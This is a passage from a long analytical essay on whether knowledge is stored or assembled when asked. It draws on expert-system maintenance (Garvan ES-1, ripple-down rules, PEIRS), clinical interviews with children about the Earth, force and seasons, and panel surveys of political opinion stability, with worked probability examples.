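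Menzies accepted the weak version and rejected the strong one, partly because of what happened to a theory of how people reason about physical processes. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had asked for the theory's underlying logical axioms, and by 1987 had decided that writing them down was impossible, but other researchers later implemented the theory on top of a logic-based system. Menzies also thought that Vera and Simon's defence of symbols damages only the strong version, because a program can consist entirely of symbols and still need constant revision.

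The test of the weak version runs like this:

1. If using knowledge leaves it unchanged, maintenance in a static domain should stop once the rules have arrived at the truth.
2. Garvan ES-1 worked in a static domain, and after years of maintenance it had not stopped needing changes.
3. So using knowledge changes it.

Menzies looked for support in a graph of the program's size over time. He thought linear growth would favour the weak version, while a logarithmic curve would count against it because growth would be slowing as the rules approached the truth. The points fitted both, and Menzies acknowledges that the institute retired the program before there was enough data to choose between them. He adds that even if the logarithmic curve is right, the rules could take years to approach the truth.

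The choice of curve creates a further problem. If the number of rules after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = *a* + *b* ln *t*,

then the engineers add *b* ln 2 rules between the first year and the second, the same number between the second and the fourth, and the same again between the fourth and the eighth. Growth slows but never stops. A logarithmic curve therefore describes a program that nobody finishes, and it is odd evidence for the claim that maintenance comes to an end. A program that was approaching completion would need a curve with a ceiling, such as *S*(*t*) = *M*(1 − e^(−*kt*)), where *M* is the final number of rules and *k* sets how quickly the engineers get there. Over a few years, all three curves can look much alike.

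### Geologists after twelve weeks

Mildred Shaw came closer to asking experts the same thing twice. According to Menzies, geological experts in her study built models of the same domain, then reviewed each other's work and, after twelve weeks, their own. One expert understood only three-fifths of her own earlier work. She understood 31.2% of one colleague's knowledge base and agreed with 8.3% of it.

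Those figures are startling, but they depend heavily on the scoring. Shaw and Gaines's *Comparing Conceptual Structures* describes what appears to be the same study, of three geographers who specialised in mapping techniques for geological exploration. Each expert rated a set of techniques, such as hand contouring, on scales that expert had proposed, such as "local" to "global". A colleague then rated the same techniques on the same scales without seeing the first ratings.

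In one of these exchanges, two experts rated eleven techniques from 1 to 5. Their ratings of a technique could differ by at most 4 points, so on any one scale the differences could add up to at most 44. If *D* is the actual total, the published scores fit the formula

match = 100 × (1 − *D*/44).

On the scale from "interval data" to "nominal data", the experts differed by 3 points on one technique and 1 point on another, which gives a match of 90.9. On the scale from "requires no model" to "requires model", they differed by a total of 23 points, and the match was only 47.7.

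Shaw and Gaines set the threshold for agreement at 80, which is fairly demanding, since two people filling in the ratings at random would score 60 on average. In the comparison by technique, only one of eleven techniques met the threshold, and the figure given is again 8.3%, although one in eleven is 9.1%. Another seven scored between 70 and 80. The two experts disagreed about a good deal, but 8.3% agreement does not mean that they contradicted each other on the other 91.7%.

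Some of the disagreement was also about words. Two experts disagreed about whether a technique called probability mapping required a model, and when the researchers asked why, they found that the two meant different things by "model". Shaw and Gaines therefore also checked whether one expert had a scale, under any name, that sorted the techniques in the same way as a colleague's. One expert's "mathematically complex", for example, sorted them in much the same way as the other's "heavy computing load". By this more generous measure, the overlap between two of the experts was 62.5% in one direction and 61.1% in the other.

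The twelve-week result matters most for Menzies, and it has the same weaknesses. The expert who had trouble with her own earlier work may have changed her mind, used a word differently, or rated a few techniques carelessly on one of the two occasions. A second review after one day would have helped, because if she had done no better then, the twelve-week gap would be an unlikely cause.

### Methods that engineers could reuse

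Some engineers reported that a description of expert knowledge written for one program helped a great deal with the next, which we wouldn't expect if experts produced knowledge to fit the occasion. The engineers separated a program's problem-solving method from its facts about diseases or lifts, and reused the method in other programs. One such method is to propose a design, then fix whatever violates the constraints.

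Menzies picks out two studies as the best evidence against the situated view. J. Runkel reported large amounts of word-for-word reuse. D. Marques and colleagues built applications from a toolkit of 13 ready-made mechanisms, such as "classify", "schedule" and "monitor". Across nine applications, development took 1 to 17 days with the toolkit and 63 to 250 days without it.

Menzies doubts both results because Runkel did not control the resources used or report how long the work took, and Marques and colleagues did not properly control what the developers were building. These are serious faults, and easier applications might account for part of the saving. But the slowest project with the toolkit took about a quarter as long as the fastest one without it. I would be surprised if the toolkit contributed nothing, so some descriptions of how to solve problems probably still worked in a new setting.

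An experiment by C. Corbridge and colleagues, described in Menzies's *Evaluation Issues for Problem Solving Methods* (1998), suggested the opposite. Participants had two hours to extract disorders and other medical knowledge from a transcript of a doctor talking to a patient. Some had a model of diagnosis that researchers had developed over more than a decade, some had a vague model that the experimenters had invented the night before, and some had no model. The experimenters detected no difference in performance between the two groups with models, and the group without one did best.

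That result weakened the case for models of diagnosis. It is weaker evidence about experts, because the participants were picking knowledge out of someone else's conversation rather than stating their own. Two hours may also have been too short for a complicated tool to show a benefit. When a reviewer of the 1996 paper objected that the Corbridge results were too premature to support the situated view, Menzies agreed that his evidence was "not convincing" and claimed only that it was suggestive.

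### Frogs, leopards and toads

Compton and Jansen concluded from Garvan ES-1 that if experts are good at justifying a conclusion in context, engineers should collect each justification in context and store that context with it. Their method, ripple-down rules, starts with an almost empty program and has the expert correct its mistakes on actual cases. The expert never has to state a rule that covers the whole domain.

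Richards explains the method with five animals. The program begins with one default rule, which applies to everything and gives no useful answer. In the table, which follows her example, the expert chooses short back legs as the feature for the toad and stripes for the tiger.

| New case | Program's answer | What the expert adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frog: croaks, breeds in water | None | Rule 1: if it croaks, it is a frog |
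| Leopard: growls, has black spots, suckles its young | None | Rule 2, for animals that fail rule 1: if it has black spots, it is a leopard |
| Toad: croaks, has short back legs and black spots, breeds in water | Frog | Rule 3, an exception to rule 1: if it has short back legs, it is a toad |
| Tiger: growls, has stripes, suckles its young | None | Rule 4, for animals that fail rules 1 and 2: if it has stripes, it is a tiger |
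| Panther: is black with black spots, suckles its young | Leopard | Rule 5, an exception to rule 2: if it is black, it is a panther |

The toad example shows how an expert corrects the program. The program tries rule 1, finds that the animal croaks and answers "frog". It never reaches rule 2, so the black spots make no difference. The expert rejects the answer and enters "toad". The program has kept the original frog alongside rule 1, as what the method's designers call a cornerstone case, and the expert now has to name a feature that distinguishes the toad from that frog, such as its short back legs.

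The program attaches the new rule to rule 1 as an exception and leaves rule 1 unchanged. It will now correctly classify the next toad with short back legs. It will still classify the original frog as a frog, because the exception does not apply to that frog. The leopard's classification will also stay the same, because the leopard never croaked and so never reaches the exception. An engineer editing an ordinary set of rules would have had to check whether changing the definition of a frog had made any other classifications wrong.

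The finished rules depend on the order in which the animals arrive. If the toad had come first, the program might have started with "if it croaks, it is a toad" and made the frog the exception. The zoologist could have known the same things in both cases, so the rules should not be read as a copy of what the zoologist knew.

### PEIRS

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. According to Preston, Compton and colleagues, the method lets experts create and maintain their own knowledge base. The hospital's experts built PEIRS without a knowledge engineer while it was already commenting on patients' results. It had 1,600 rules, according to a 1993 paper on the system.

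Menzies reports that PEIRS covered about 20% of human biochemistry and that its diagnoses were 99% accurate. It was easy to maintain, and he estimates that a ripple-down system of 2,000 rules takes a few minutes of upkeep a day in total. Its funders still budgeted permanently for maintenance, because they expected an expert to keep reviewing its diagnoses and changing some of the rules every day.

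Garvan ES-1 also became easier to manage in the new format. Its roughly 650 rules shrank to about 550 simpler ones, and the builders could add ten rules an hour instead of about two a day. Much of the difficulty of maintaining the old version must have come from rules interfering with one another rather than from changes in the experts' knowledge.

PEIRS is a striking success for Compton and Jansen's advice on how to question experts, but it is harder to use as evidence about whether knowledge changes. Nobody deletes or edits rules in a ripple-down system, so a change of mind and a newly discovered exception both appear in the record as one more rule. If anything, the accuracy figure suggests that the experts' knowledge was stable. Rules they had written for old cases kept giving the right answers for new ones, which would be unlikely if their judgement of similar cases had been shifting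 much from month to month.

### Rare cases or changed knowledge?

Suppose the zoologist had picked black spots instead of short back legs as the difference between the toad and the frog. Those two animals do differ in that way, but the program would then have classified the next spotted frog as a toad. The zoologist would have had to add another exception, even if they had known for thirty years that some frogs have spots. The rules would have grown although neither the animals nor the zoologist's knowledge had changed.

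This is the main rival explanation of the Garvan record, and I think it accounts for most of it. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, a later paper on ripple-down rules, deals with parts of a domain where cases are extremely rare or never occur. It describes a strategy in which the program issues a warning whenever a case differs from those it has already processed, so nobody has to write rules for such cases in advance.

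Testing also often misses rare cases. XCON, a program that configured computer orders, passed its first trials in 1979, when twelve experts assessed its work on ten orders and judged it proficient. A year later it was doing the job poorly. Menzies notes that the trials had covered only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

Rare cases could keep engineers adding rules for years, as an invented example shows. Suppose thyroid reports include 300 unusual kinds of case, each appearing on average once in 20,000 reports. Together they make up only 1.5% of the work. At 6,000 reports a year, each kind has a 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, chance of appearing in any one year. The experts would meet about 78 of the 300 kinds for the first time in the first year, 58 in the second and 23 in the fifth. After five years, about as long as the known record of work on Garvan ES-1, some 67 kinds would still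 not have appeared. Each new kind might need a rule when it appeared, even if the experts had known from the start what to say about it.

Menzies (1999), *Knowledge maintenance*, supports the weak version with a machine-learning study that fits this explanation at least as well. J. Catlett took eleven problems and had a program learn decision trees, which are branching sets of rules, from either all the training examples or a random half of them. The trees from the full sets were more accurate in every case, but they reduced error by only 0.97% on average and were 53% larger. Menzies treats this result, like the Garvan record, as a sign that more experience can always improve a description, which is probably true. But Catlett's program learned from fixed collections of examples with no expert involved, so its trees could grow without any change in anyone's existing knowledge.

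The claim that using knowledge changes it is also ambiguous. If it means that experts learn from new cases, hardly anyone would disagree, and it is compatible with the stored account, because a person who stores one fact today can store another tomorrow. Compton and B. Feldman, for example, checked a published model of how the body regulates glucose and found that it could explain only 69% of the known observations. Menzies later ran a fuller check, which lowered the figure to 55%. When the researchers showed the errors to G. A. Smythe, whose model it was, he found them novel and exciting. He had learned something about his own theory, but this does not show that he had made it up for the occasion when he first wrote it down.

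Rare cases don't explain everything in the Garvan record. Compton described major insights and major conceptual errors as well as additions, and a conceptual error sounds like more than a missing exception. The expert could have been wrong, or the engineer could have misunderstood something the expert said correctly. A graph of the number of rules can't separate these explanations, and neither could the experiment Menzies later proposed. He would have dismissed the weak version as irrelevant to building expert systems if the number of useful changes levelled off soon after a program went into service, but that timing also depends on how many rare cases there are and how quickly they turn up.

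The builders could have learned more by slipping old test results, with the comments removed, among the new ones. If an expert gave the old results the same comment as before, even though the rule behind it had since needed three repairs, the rule would be at fault, not a change in the expert's judgement. A different comment would be better evidence for Menzies if experts contradicted themselves more often after a year than after a week.

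## Interviews with children and students about science

Researchers in science education ask a child many different questions about one subject in a single sitting, then check whether one underlying idea could have produced all the answers. If it could, they usually conclude that the child held that idea before the interview.

The main tool in this research is the clinical interview. The interviewer starts with an open question, follows up until the answer is clear, and often asks for a drawing. In *Some Assembly Required* (Sherin, Krakowski and Lee, 2012), the opening question was "Why is it warmer in the summer and colder in the winter?" The interviewer could also raise a standard challenge, such as asking whether the student had heard that it can be winter somewhere else when it is summer here. The researcher then infers what the student believes from the answers, which is the step researchers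 disagree about most.

### The shape of the Earth

Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, interviewed 60 children aged six to ten, asking what shape the Earth is and where you would end up if you walked in a straight line for many days. A child who pictures the Earth as a pancake rather than a ball should expect to reach an edge. Forty-nine of the children (82%) answered throughout as if they were using one of about six models.

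Most of the children's models of the Earth were wrong. In one, the Earth is a hollow ball and people live inside it on flat ground. In another, there are two Earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one that people live on. Adults are unlikely to have taught the children either of these. Vosniadou and Brewer proposed that children first believe the Earth is flat, then hear from adults that it is round, and invent a model that fits both ideas. They called these synthetic models.

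According to Stella Vosniadou's framework theory, young children build a loose but fairly coherent set of assumptions from everyday experience, for example that unsupported things fall and that space has an up and a down. Children can't state these assumptions, but the assumptions limit which explanations make sense to them.

The main rival view is Andrea diSessa's "knowledge in pieces". In this view, intuitive physics consists of hundreds or thousands of small ideas, such as "more effort gets more result", and each situation brings some of them to mind. The ideas may last for years without adding up to a theory.

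Michael Siegal and colleagues showed Australian and English children plastic models and offered them a choice of answers. Even four- and five-year-olds in Australia often gave scientifically correct answers, but most children who did not yet have the full scientific picture answered inconsistently from one question to the next.

Nobes, Moore and colleagues (2003), in *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community*, used the same approach with 167 London children aged four to eight. Each child chose a ball, a ball with a flat top or a disc to represent the earth, and then answered three more questions. Most children (85%) chose the ball, 67% said it was impossible to fall off the edge, 71% said people can live all over the world, and 53% said the sky is all around the earth.

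Nobes and colleagues then worked out what would happen if each child's four answers had nothing to do with one another. The proportion getting all four right would be about

0.85 × 0.67 × 0.71 × 0.53 ≈ 0.21.

Of the 162 children in this analysis, 44 (27%) got all four questions right. Older children did better on every question except the one about falling off, which by itself would push that share above 21%. When Nobes and colleagues added the answer patterns that fit Vosniadou and Brewer's other models, the total was 35.8%. If the answers were unconnected, the expected total was 31.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only one child gave the full flat-Earth pattern.

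Both methods probably bias the results toward what their users expected. According to Nobes and colleagues, Vosniadou and Brewer adjusted their definitions of the models after seeing the answers, and let each child give one answer that contradicted the model. Some of their questions also overlapped, so a child who had just said that the Earth has no edge was unlikely to say that people fall off it.

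Forced-choice questions have the opposite fault, because a child who guesses between two answers will be right half the time. The four- and five-year-olds in London scored 53% on whether people can live all over the world, about what guessing would produce. Guesses are also unrelated, so a child who guesses a lot will seem to have fragmented knowledge.

The most informative comparison used both methods on the same children. In a study by Martin and colleagues, which Nobes and colleagues describe, children drew the Earth and, two weeks earlier or later, chose among plastic models of it. The drawings looked much like those Vosniadou and Brewer had collected, but most children's drawings had little or no relation to the model they chose. Many who drew what looked like a flat or double Earth chose the spherical model.

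But drawing can't be the whole explanation, because another team used clay and ready-made models instead and still found children who answered consistently as if the Earth were a sphere, a hollow sphere or a flat disc. The team found no double Earths, so that model may arise partly because it is hard to draw people standing on a ball.

Researchers on both sides have since directly compared the two ways of asking. Sherin and colleagues report that these comparisons confirmed that the results conflicted because of how the children were asked, and that researchers now disagree about which method is better. Bryce and Blown, who followed children in China and New Zealand over time, suggest that different questions reach different layers of a child's knowledge, and that researchers who want to reach the intuitive layer should keep globes out of the room. If they are right, a child who draws the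 Earth as a flat disc one week and picks a ball the next did not necessarily make up either answer.

### What counts as a force

The dispute over force followed a similar course, except that this time the second team tried to copy the first team's method. Christos Ioannides and Vosniadou showed 105 Greek pupils, from kindergarten to ninth grade, simple drawings of objects such as a stone on the ground, a stone on a hilltop and a stone in flight. Across 27 questions they asked whether there was a force on the object, and why. They then compared each pupil's answers with those that someone using a single meaning of "force" would give. diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, set out the results:

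| Meaning of "force" | When there is a force on a stone | Pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | When it is big or heavy | 11 |
| Internal, affected by movement | When it is big or heavy, but less if it is moving or likely to fall | 4 |
| Internal and acquired | When it is big or heavy, with more if it is set moving | 24 |
| Acquired | When it is moving | 18 |
| Acquired, plus push or pull | When it is moving or someone is pushing it | 15 |
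| Push or pull | Only when someone is pushing it | 1 |
| Gravity and other | Gravity acts on it, along with other forces | 20 |
| Mixed | No consistent meaning | 12 |

Of the 105 pupils, 93 (89%) stuck to one meaning. diSessa and colleagues expected a similar result when they put a shortened version of the questions to 30 American children and teenagers, but only five fully matched any of the meanings, all in the vague "gravity and other" category. When the researchers left out the preschoolers, who were hard to interview, and allowed two mismatches in ten sets of questions, 10 of the remaining 21 pupils matched.

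They had also asked one question twice in identical words, and four of the 21 older pupils changed their answer within the same interview. This matters for the main result. If, as a rough model, each answer has probability *e* of being a slip, two answers to the same yes-or-no question will disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Setting this equal to 4/21 gives *e* ≈ 0.11.

Each set had three parts. If slips occurred independently in each part, a pupil with a settled meaning of "force" would get at least eight of the ten sets right only about 42% of the time. The actual figure was 10 out of 21, or 48%, so measurement error alone could have produced the low match. However, four pupils are a weak basis for an estimate, and if slips came in clusters, they would affect fewer sets and explain less of the low match.

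The Greek result is very surprising given the same slip rate, because a pupil who slipped that often would get through 27 questions without a slip only about 5% of the time. Either the Greek pupils slipped much less often, or the scoring was quite lenient.

A further experiment by diSessa and colleagues is harder to explain as random slips. They showed pupils a ball whirling in a circle on a string and a ball running round inside a circular tube. None of the Greek study's meanings of force gives a reason to treat the two differently, and in physics they are equivalent. The researchers predicted that pupils would be more likely to see a force in the string, because a string seems to pull while a tube only seems to guide. Twelve of 18 pupils said the forces differed. Six of those twelve said the force was greater with the string or existed only there, and none favoured the tube, whereas random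 slips would have produced answers in both directions.

Clark, Menekse and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, describe attempts to explain why the Greek and American results were so different. Possible explanations included the scoring and the language, since the Greek word for force, *dynamis*, also means power or strength in everyday speech. A Turkish study that scored its interviews with both teams' schemes found a level of consistency between the two original results, but closer to the American one.

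Clark's group then interviewed 201 students in the United States, the Philippines, Turkey, China and Mexico, again using both schemes. The choice of scheme was unlikely to explain the disagreement, and the differences between countries were too small to account for it. Overall, the results were closer to those of diSessa and colleagues. The high consistency of the Greek pupils therefore remains largely unexplained. In a later comparison of 78 students in two Turkish cities, which share a national curriculum, Clark and colleagues found differences by age and by school specialism but none between the cities. This fits the idea that schooling affects students' consistency, but does not prove it.

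### Whether teaching breaks up a coherent theory

In *Conceptual Change from the Framework Theory Side of the Fence* (2013), Vosniadou and Irini Skopeliti respond to findings of inconsistency by arguing that fragmentation often results from teaching. A child begins with a fairly coherent view, learns a scientific fact that conflicts with it, and adds the fact without noticing the conflict.

In a study near Athens, 79 third- and fifth-graders each wrote an explanation of day and night, read a short text, recalled it and wrote another explanation. Only seven could already explain day and night scientifically. Some children read that the Sun goes down behind the mountains, and others read a scientific text saying that the Earth turns. A third-grader called Peter first wrote that the Sun goes behind the mountains. After reading that the Earth turns, he wrote that when it turns, the Sun moves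 to another country. Among the children who started with an everyday explanation and read the scientific text, all but one distorted what they had read.

This is good evidence that new information can produce a muddle, but weaker evidence that a coherent theory came first, because a child who had only pieces of knowledge would also mix a new piece with the old ones. A better test is whether younger children, who have had less teaching, are more consistent than older ones. The London study slightly supports an early coherent theory, since the youngest children's answers departed furthest from the pattern expected if answers were unconnected. The Greek study points the other way. None of its 30 ninth-graders had a mixed meaning of force, compared with six of the 30 fourth-graders and two of the 15 kindergartners.

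The two camps have also moved closer together. Vosniadou and Skopeliti accept that students often build explanations on the spot for a particular situation and may change them when the context changes. In turn, diSessa and colleagues say that students' ideas are not random and that some of the pieces apply very widely.

### Leslie explains the summer

Sherin and colleagues thought researchers should stop asking whether students have theories in general and instead look at how a student produces an answer from one moment to the next. They had 54 interviews about the seasons and climate with students aged about 12 to 14. One was with an eighth-grader they call Leslie, whose first attempt to explain why summer is warmer took well under a minute.

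| What Leslie says | Pieces she draws on | Her explanation at that point |
|---|---|---|
| She mentions daylight saving time and says there is more daylight in summer | Summer days are longer; the Sun gives heat; more of a cause gives more of an effect | Summer is warmer because the days are longer |
| The Earth's "circulation" and its axis have to do with summer and winter | The Earth moves; the word "axis" belongs here somehow | None that she spells out |
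| It depends where you are: India is near the equator and always hot, and it gets colder further north | Places differ in climate; the equator is hot; the Sun gives heat | The north is colder because it gets less sun |
| "I can't really say less sun", because there is a lot of snow and ice up there | Snow and ice are cold; a remembered picture of sunlit snow | The north is cold because of the snow and ice |

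In the last row, Leslie corrects herself, dropping an explanation halfway through a sentence. Sherin, Lee and Krakowski explain in *Conceptual Dynamics in Clinical Interviews* that the reason came out later in the interview. She vividly remembered photographs of a snowy landscape in bright sunshine, so she knew that a cold place can get plenty of sun.

By then she was explaining why the north is cold, which is a different question from why summer is warm. Later she settled on yet another explanation, that the side of the Earth facing the Sun has summer and then has winter when the Earth's rotation turns it away. Taken literally, this would mean that every place has a summer and a winter each day.

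A researcher who recorded only Leslie's first explanation would report that she believed longer days make summers warm, which is partly correct. Recording only her last explanation would lead a researcher to report a serious misconception. Leslie gave both explanations, but she doesn't seem to have had either one fully formed before the interviewer asked.

### How an interview changes the explanation

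Sherin and colleagues distinguish the lasting pieces of a student's knowledge from the temporary explanation the student makes out of them. They compare this to reading a story about John, who is on his way to school and worried about controlling the maths class. Most readers first take John for a pupil and then for a teacher, until they learn that he is the janitor. Their understanding of the story changes twice while their knowledge of schools stays the same.

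In their view, an interview produces the same kind of short-term conceptual change. Each question, challenge or drawing brings only some pieces of knowledge to mind, and the student puts together a new explanation from them.

The clearest example is a student called Kelly, who began by saying that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer and further away in winter, and drew it in two positions on its orbit. The interviewer then asked her to mark where "we" are in each season. She put the winter mark on the side of the Earth facing away from the Sun. When the interviewer asked why, she began to explain the seasons by which side faces the Sun. The request for a mark seems to have led her to the new explanation.

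Explanations of this kind were common in the 54 interviews but rare in other research on the seasons. Sherin and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they asked every student to draw a picture and mark a location on it. Counts of how many students "have" a particular misconception may therefore depend partly on how the students were questioned.

Challenges can work the same way. Angela also gave the distance explanation, and her quick, confident "That's because" suggested she was recalling it. When the interviewer mentioned that Australia has winter during the northern summer, she laughed nervously and asked for a fresh sheet of paper. She already knew this because her family had been planning a trip there, but it had not come to mind while she was explaining the seasons. She gave up her explanation and couldn't find another.

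Other students kept their explanations. Jill, faced with the same challenge, decided that Australia must just get "weird seasons". Mark stayed with an explanation based on the Earth's tilt, which was largely correct and which he had probably met before. The interviews show that students' explanations can change within minutes, but Sherin and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate what can happen and did not count how often it did.

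Shaban and Wilkerson (2019), in *The co-construction of epistemological framing in clinical interviews*, studied two students reasoning about evaporation and condensation. The way each student took part shifted during the interview, and so did the knowledge they displayed. The interviewer's behaviour could not fully explain these shifts.

### Pieces and settled theories

Interviews are quite good at showing which pieces of knowledge a student has available. Nobody told Leslie during the interview that India is near the equator, or Angela that Australian winters are mild, so each must have known this already. Interviews are less reliable with very young children. Some of diSessa's preschoolers attributed forces to "little lobsters", but they were more likely to be playing than reporting a belief.

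Leaving a fact out of an explanation is weak evidence that a student doesn't know it. A boy called Edgar explained the seasons without mentioning that the Earth goes round the Sun. The interviewer asked whether the Earth moved in any other way, and Edgar at once traced an orbit with his hand. Within seconds he switched to an explanation based on distance, and when asked about the change he said his first explanation had been wrong.

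A settled theory is much harder to establish, because a student who keeps to one explanation for twenty minutes may be remembering what they said at the start. Repeating the interview helps. In *Assembly required*, Brock, Taber and Watts (2023) met four physics students aged 16 and 17 for 22 weekly sessions over about six months, returning to some of the same problems about force. They warn that it may still be hard to tell a stable combination of ideas from one that a student forms afresh each time and then discards.

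## Surveys that ask people the same question again

In a panel survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions in rounds, called waves, months or years apart. They learn much less about each person this way than from 22 weekly interviews, but they can cover thousands of people and count how many change their answers.

The best-known finding comes from a panel of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), found that many people's answers about public policy changed so much between interviews that the respondents seemed to have no opinion. He concluded that large parts of the electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs" even on issues that politicians had fought over for years, and that many people pick an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer.

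With three waves, Converse could run a sharper test than with two. Suppose the public consists only of people with fixed opinions and people who answer at random. Anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must then be answering at random, so their 1958 answer should not predict their 1960 answer. The results fitted this prediction almost perfectly on a question about electric power and housing, but the results on seven other questions could also be explained by some people having opinions that were neither fixed nor random.

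Answers in later panels were also unstable. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, say that when a question offers two sides, a middle position and "don't know", typically only about half of the public gives the same answer in two interviews a few months apart.

### Vague questions or mixed considerations

Achen (1975) attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to vague questions and response categories. He estimated how much variation this vagueness caused, applied the estimates to the main earlier study, and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency there. On this view, people have stable opinions, and each recorded answer is the true opinion plus some measurement error. For example, a man might have a firm view about unemployment benefit but be unsure whether a question about "a good standard of living" refers to it.

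Zaller and Feldman thought that both explanations left out how people arrive at an answer. They drew on Jennifer Hochschild's long interviews with 28 people about equality. One interviewee, Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work. He clearly understood the question and had opinions about it, but they supported opposite answers.

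To find out how common this was, Zaller and Feldman used a telephone survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom answered again in June. It asked about a guaranteed standard of living, government services and aid to black Americans. Half of the respondents answered each question and then immediately described what had been on their minds, while the other half talked about the issue before answering.

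One schoolteacher said emphatically in May that he wanted more federal spending because education was in crisis. In June he wanted cuts because government was too big, and he didn't mention education. Among the people who talked about an issue before answering, about two-thirds raised points on both sides of it over the two interviews.

Zaller and Feldman concluded that people usually hold a mix of considerations, which are ideas or concerns that could push them towards one answer or the other. Their answer depends on which considerations come to mind, and the order of the questions may affect which ones do. On each issue, everyone who raised at least three of the same considerations in both interviews gave the same answer both times, although this was only 11 to 13 people. Among those who repeated none, between 73% and 89% gave the same answer.

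Two other respondents show that answers alone can mislead, because a person's answer can be more or less stable than the thinking behind it. One opposed a guaranteed standard of living both times. In May he also spoke of a duty to help the needy, but in June he gave only reasons against the policy. The other switched from opposing the policy to supporting it, though he weighed much the same considerations both times.

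Zaller and Feldman were less sure how people turn considerations into an answer. In 1987 they leaned towards the idea that a single consideration usually decides the answer, because people's first answers predicted their second answers better than the balance of their comments did. According to a summary on adambrown.info, their better-known paper, *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), proposes that people average whatever considerations are salient at the time.

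### Why asking again cannot decide

Suppose a woman has ten considerations about a new bypass, seven in favour and three against. Each time an interviewer asks, she draws three at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and goes with the majority. She says yes if all three are in favour or if exactly two are, which has a probability of

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

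Her answers in two separate interviews agree if she says yes twice or no twice:

0.784² + 0.216² ≈ 0.661.

So she says yes 78.4% of the time and agrees with her earlier answer 66.1% of the time.

Her neighbour has a fixed opinion in favour of the bypass, but the interviewer records it wrongly 21.6% of the time. His recorded answer is therefore yes 78.4% of the time, and two of his recorded answers agree 66.1% of the time. Further interviews don't help to tell the two people apart if each draw and each mistake is independent of the last, because any sequence of answers is then as likely for her as for him. For example, each has a 48.2% chance of three yeses in a row.

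Researchers who suspect measurement error often average several questions on the same subject, so that errors in opposite directions cancel out. Averages are indeed more stable, but this can't decide between the two explanations either. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, explain why with a simple model:

measured attitude = true attitude + *u* + *v* + *pw*.

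Here *u* is measurement error, *v* is randomness in the considerations that come to mind, and *w* is extra randomness among people who don't know where the parties stand on the issue. *p* is 1 for those people and 0 for everyone else. Averaging reduces all three kinds of noise, so a steadier average doesn't show that the noise came from the questions.

The term "true attitude" makes the dispute even harder to settle. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge, as Norbert Schwarz does, that the average of a steady mix of considerations would look just like a true attitude. Robert Erikson, who defended Achen's approach, accepted that even people with no opinion on power and housing had a true attitude in the sense of a 0.586 probability of answering in favour. Someone with that probability would give the same answer twice only about 51% of the time. Few people would call this a stable opinion, even though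 the probability might stay the same for years.

A better test would change something that affects the answers under only one of the two explanations. If the woman thought about the bypass for longer and drew five considerations instead of three, she would say yes 83.7% of the time and give the same answer both times in 72.7% of cases. Extra thought would not make her neighbour's interviewer any less careless.

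Zaller and Feldman hoped that people who talked before answering would give more stable answers, but their answers were slightly less stable than the others'. The researchers suspected that this was because far fewer of them had said "don't know", which kept more people with weak opinions in the comparison. There was some sign that thinking first helped well-informed people. Among those who did so, answers on government services had a correlation of 0.54 with how liberal or conservative they considered themselves, compared with 0.26 among those who answered straight away. Among the least informed, thinking first tended to weaken such links.

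### Who gives the same answer twice

Another way to separate the explanations is to look at who changes their answers. Everyone in a survey gets the same questions, so if vague wording causes the instability, it should affect people who follow politics almost as much as people who don't. Earlier researchers had tried this with tests of general political knowledge, with mixed results.

Freeder and colleagues thought that these tests measured the wrong kind of knowledge. They argued that the tests should measure what Converse had called knowing "what goes with what", meaning which policies belong to the left and which to the right. Their main example is an American panel from 1972 and 1976, in which people gave their own views on taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, government health insurance and aid to minorities, and said where the presidential candidates stood. Freeder and colleagues counted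 someone as knowing the candidates' positions on an issue only if that person placed the more liberal candidate to the left of the other in both years.

They then averaged each person's own views on the four issues and correlated the 1972 average with the 1976 one:

| Issues on which people placed the candidates correctly | Correlation between 1972 and 1976 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| One | 0.55 |
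| Two | 0.54 |
| Three | 0.79 |
| All four | 0.88 |

Sorting the same people by general political knowledge produced a much smaller difference, from 0.57 in the bottom fifth to 0.67 in the top fifth.

Only 8% of respondents placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, so the figure of 0.88 comes from a few dozen people at most. But the pattern was similar across six American and British panels with four questions each, where the correlation averaged 0.82 among people who got every placement right and 0.34 among those who got none right. Averaging more questions made little difference to the second group, which is hard to explain if their real opinions were stable and only the measurement was poor.

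Correlations can exaggerate such a gap. In the simplest model, the correlation is the variance of people's true opinions divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. People who know where the candidates stand tend to have more extreme views, so their correlation would be higher even with the same amount of noise. But to explain the whole gap between 0.36 and 0.88, their true opinions would have to be about 3.6 times as spread out as other people's. Freeder and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how far each person's answers moved.

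The researchers compared each person's answers across issues. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if they knew where the parties or candidates stood on it. A general habit of paying attention to the survey can't explain this difference, because it is between answers from the same person.

People who knew the positions but disagreed with their own party also changed their answers a great deal on most issues. Freeder and colleagues take this as further evidence against the idea that informed people merely understand the questions better. But measurement error could explain some of the change. If an interviewer misrecords a loyal supporter's first answer, the supporter will be counted as disagreeing with the party and will then seem to change sides in the next wave.

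Overall, these results fit the accounts of Converse and of Zaller and Feldman better than Achen's. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on a given economic policy. The main exceptions were issues such as abortion, marijuana and busing to desegregate schools, on which even people who disagreed with their party tended to keep their views. Zaller later acknowledged that the model he developed from his work with Feldman overlooks some less conventional attitudes that are harder for politicians to shape.

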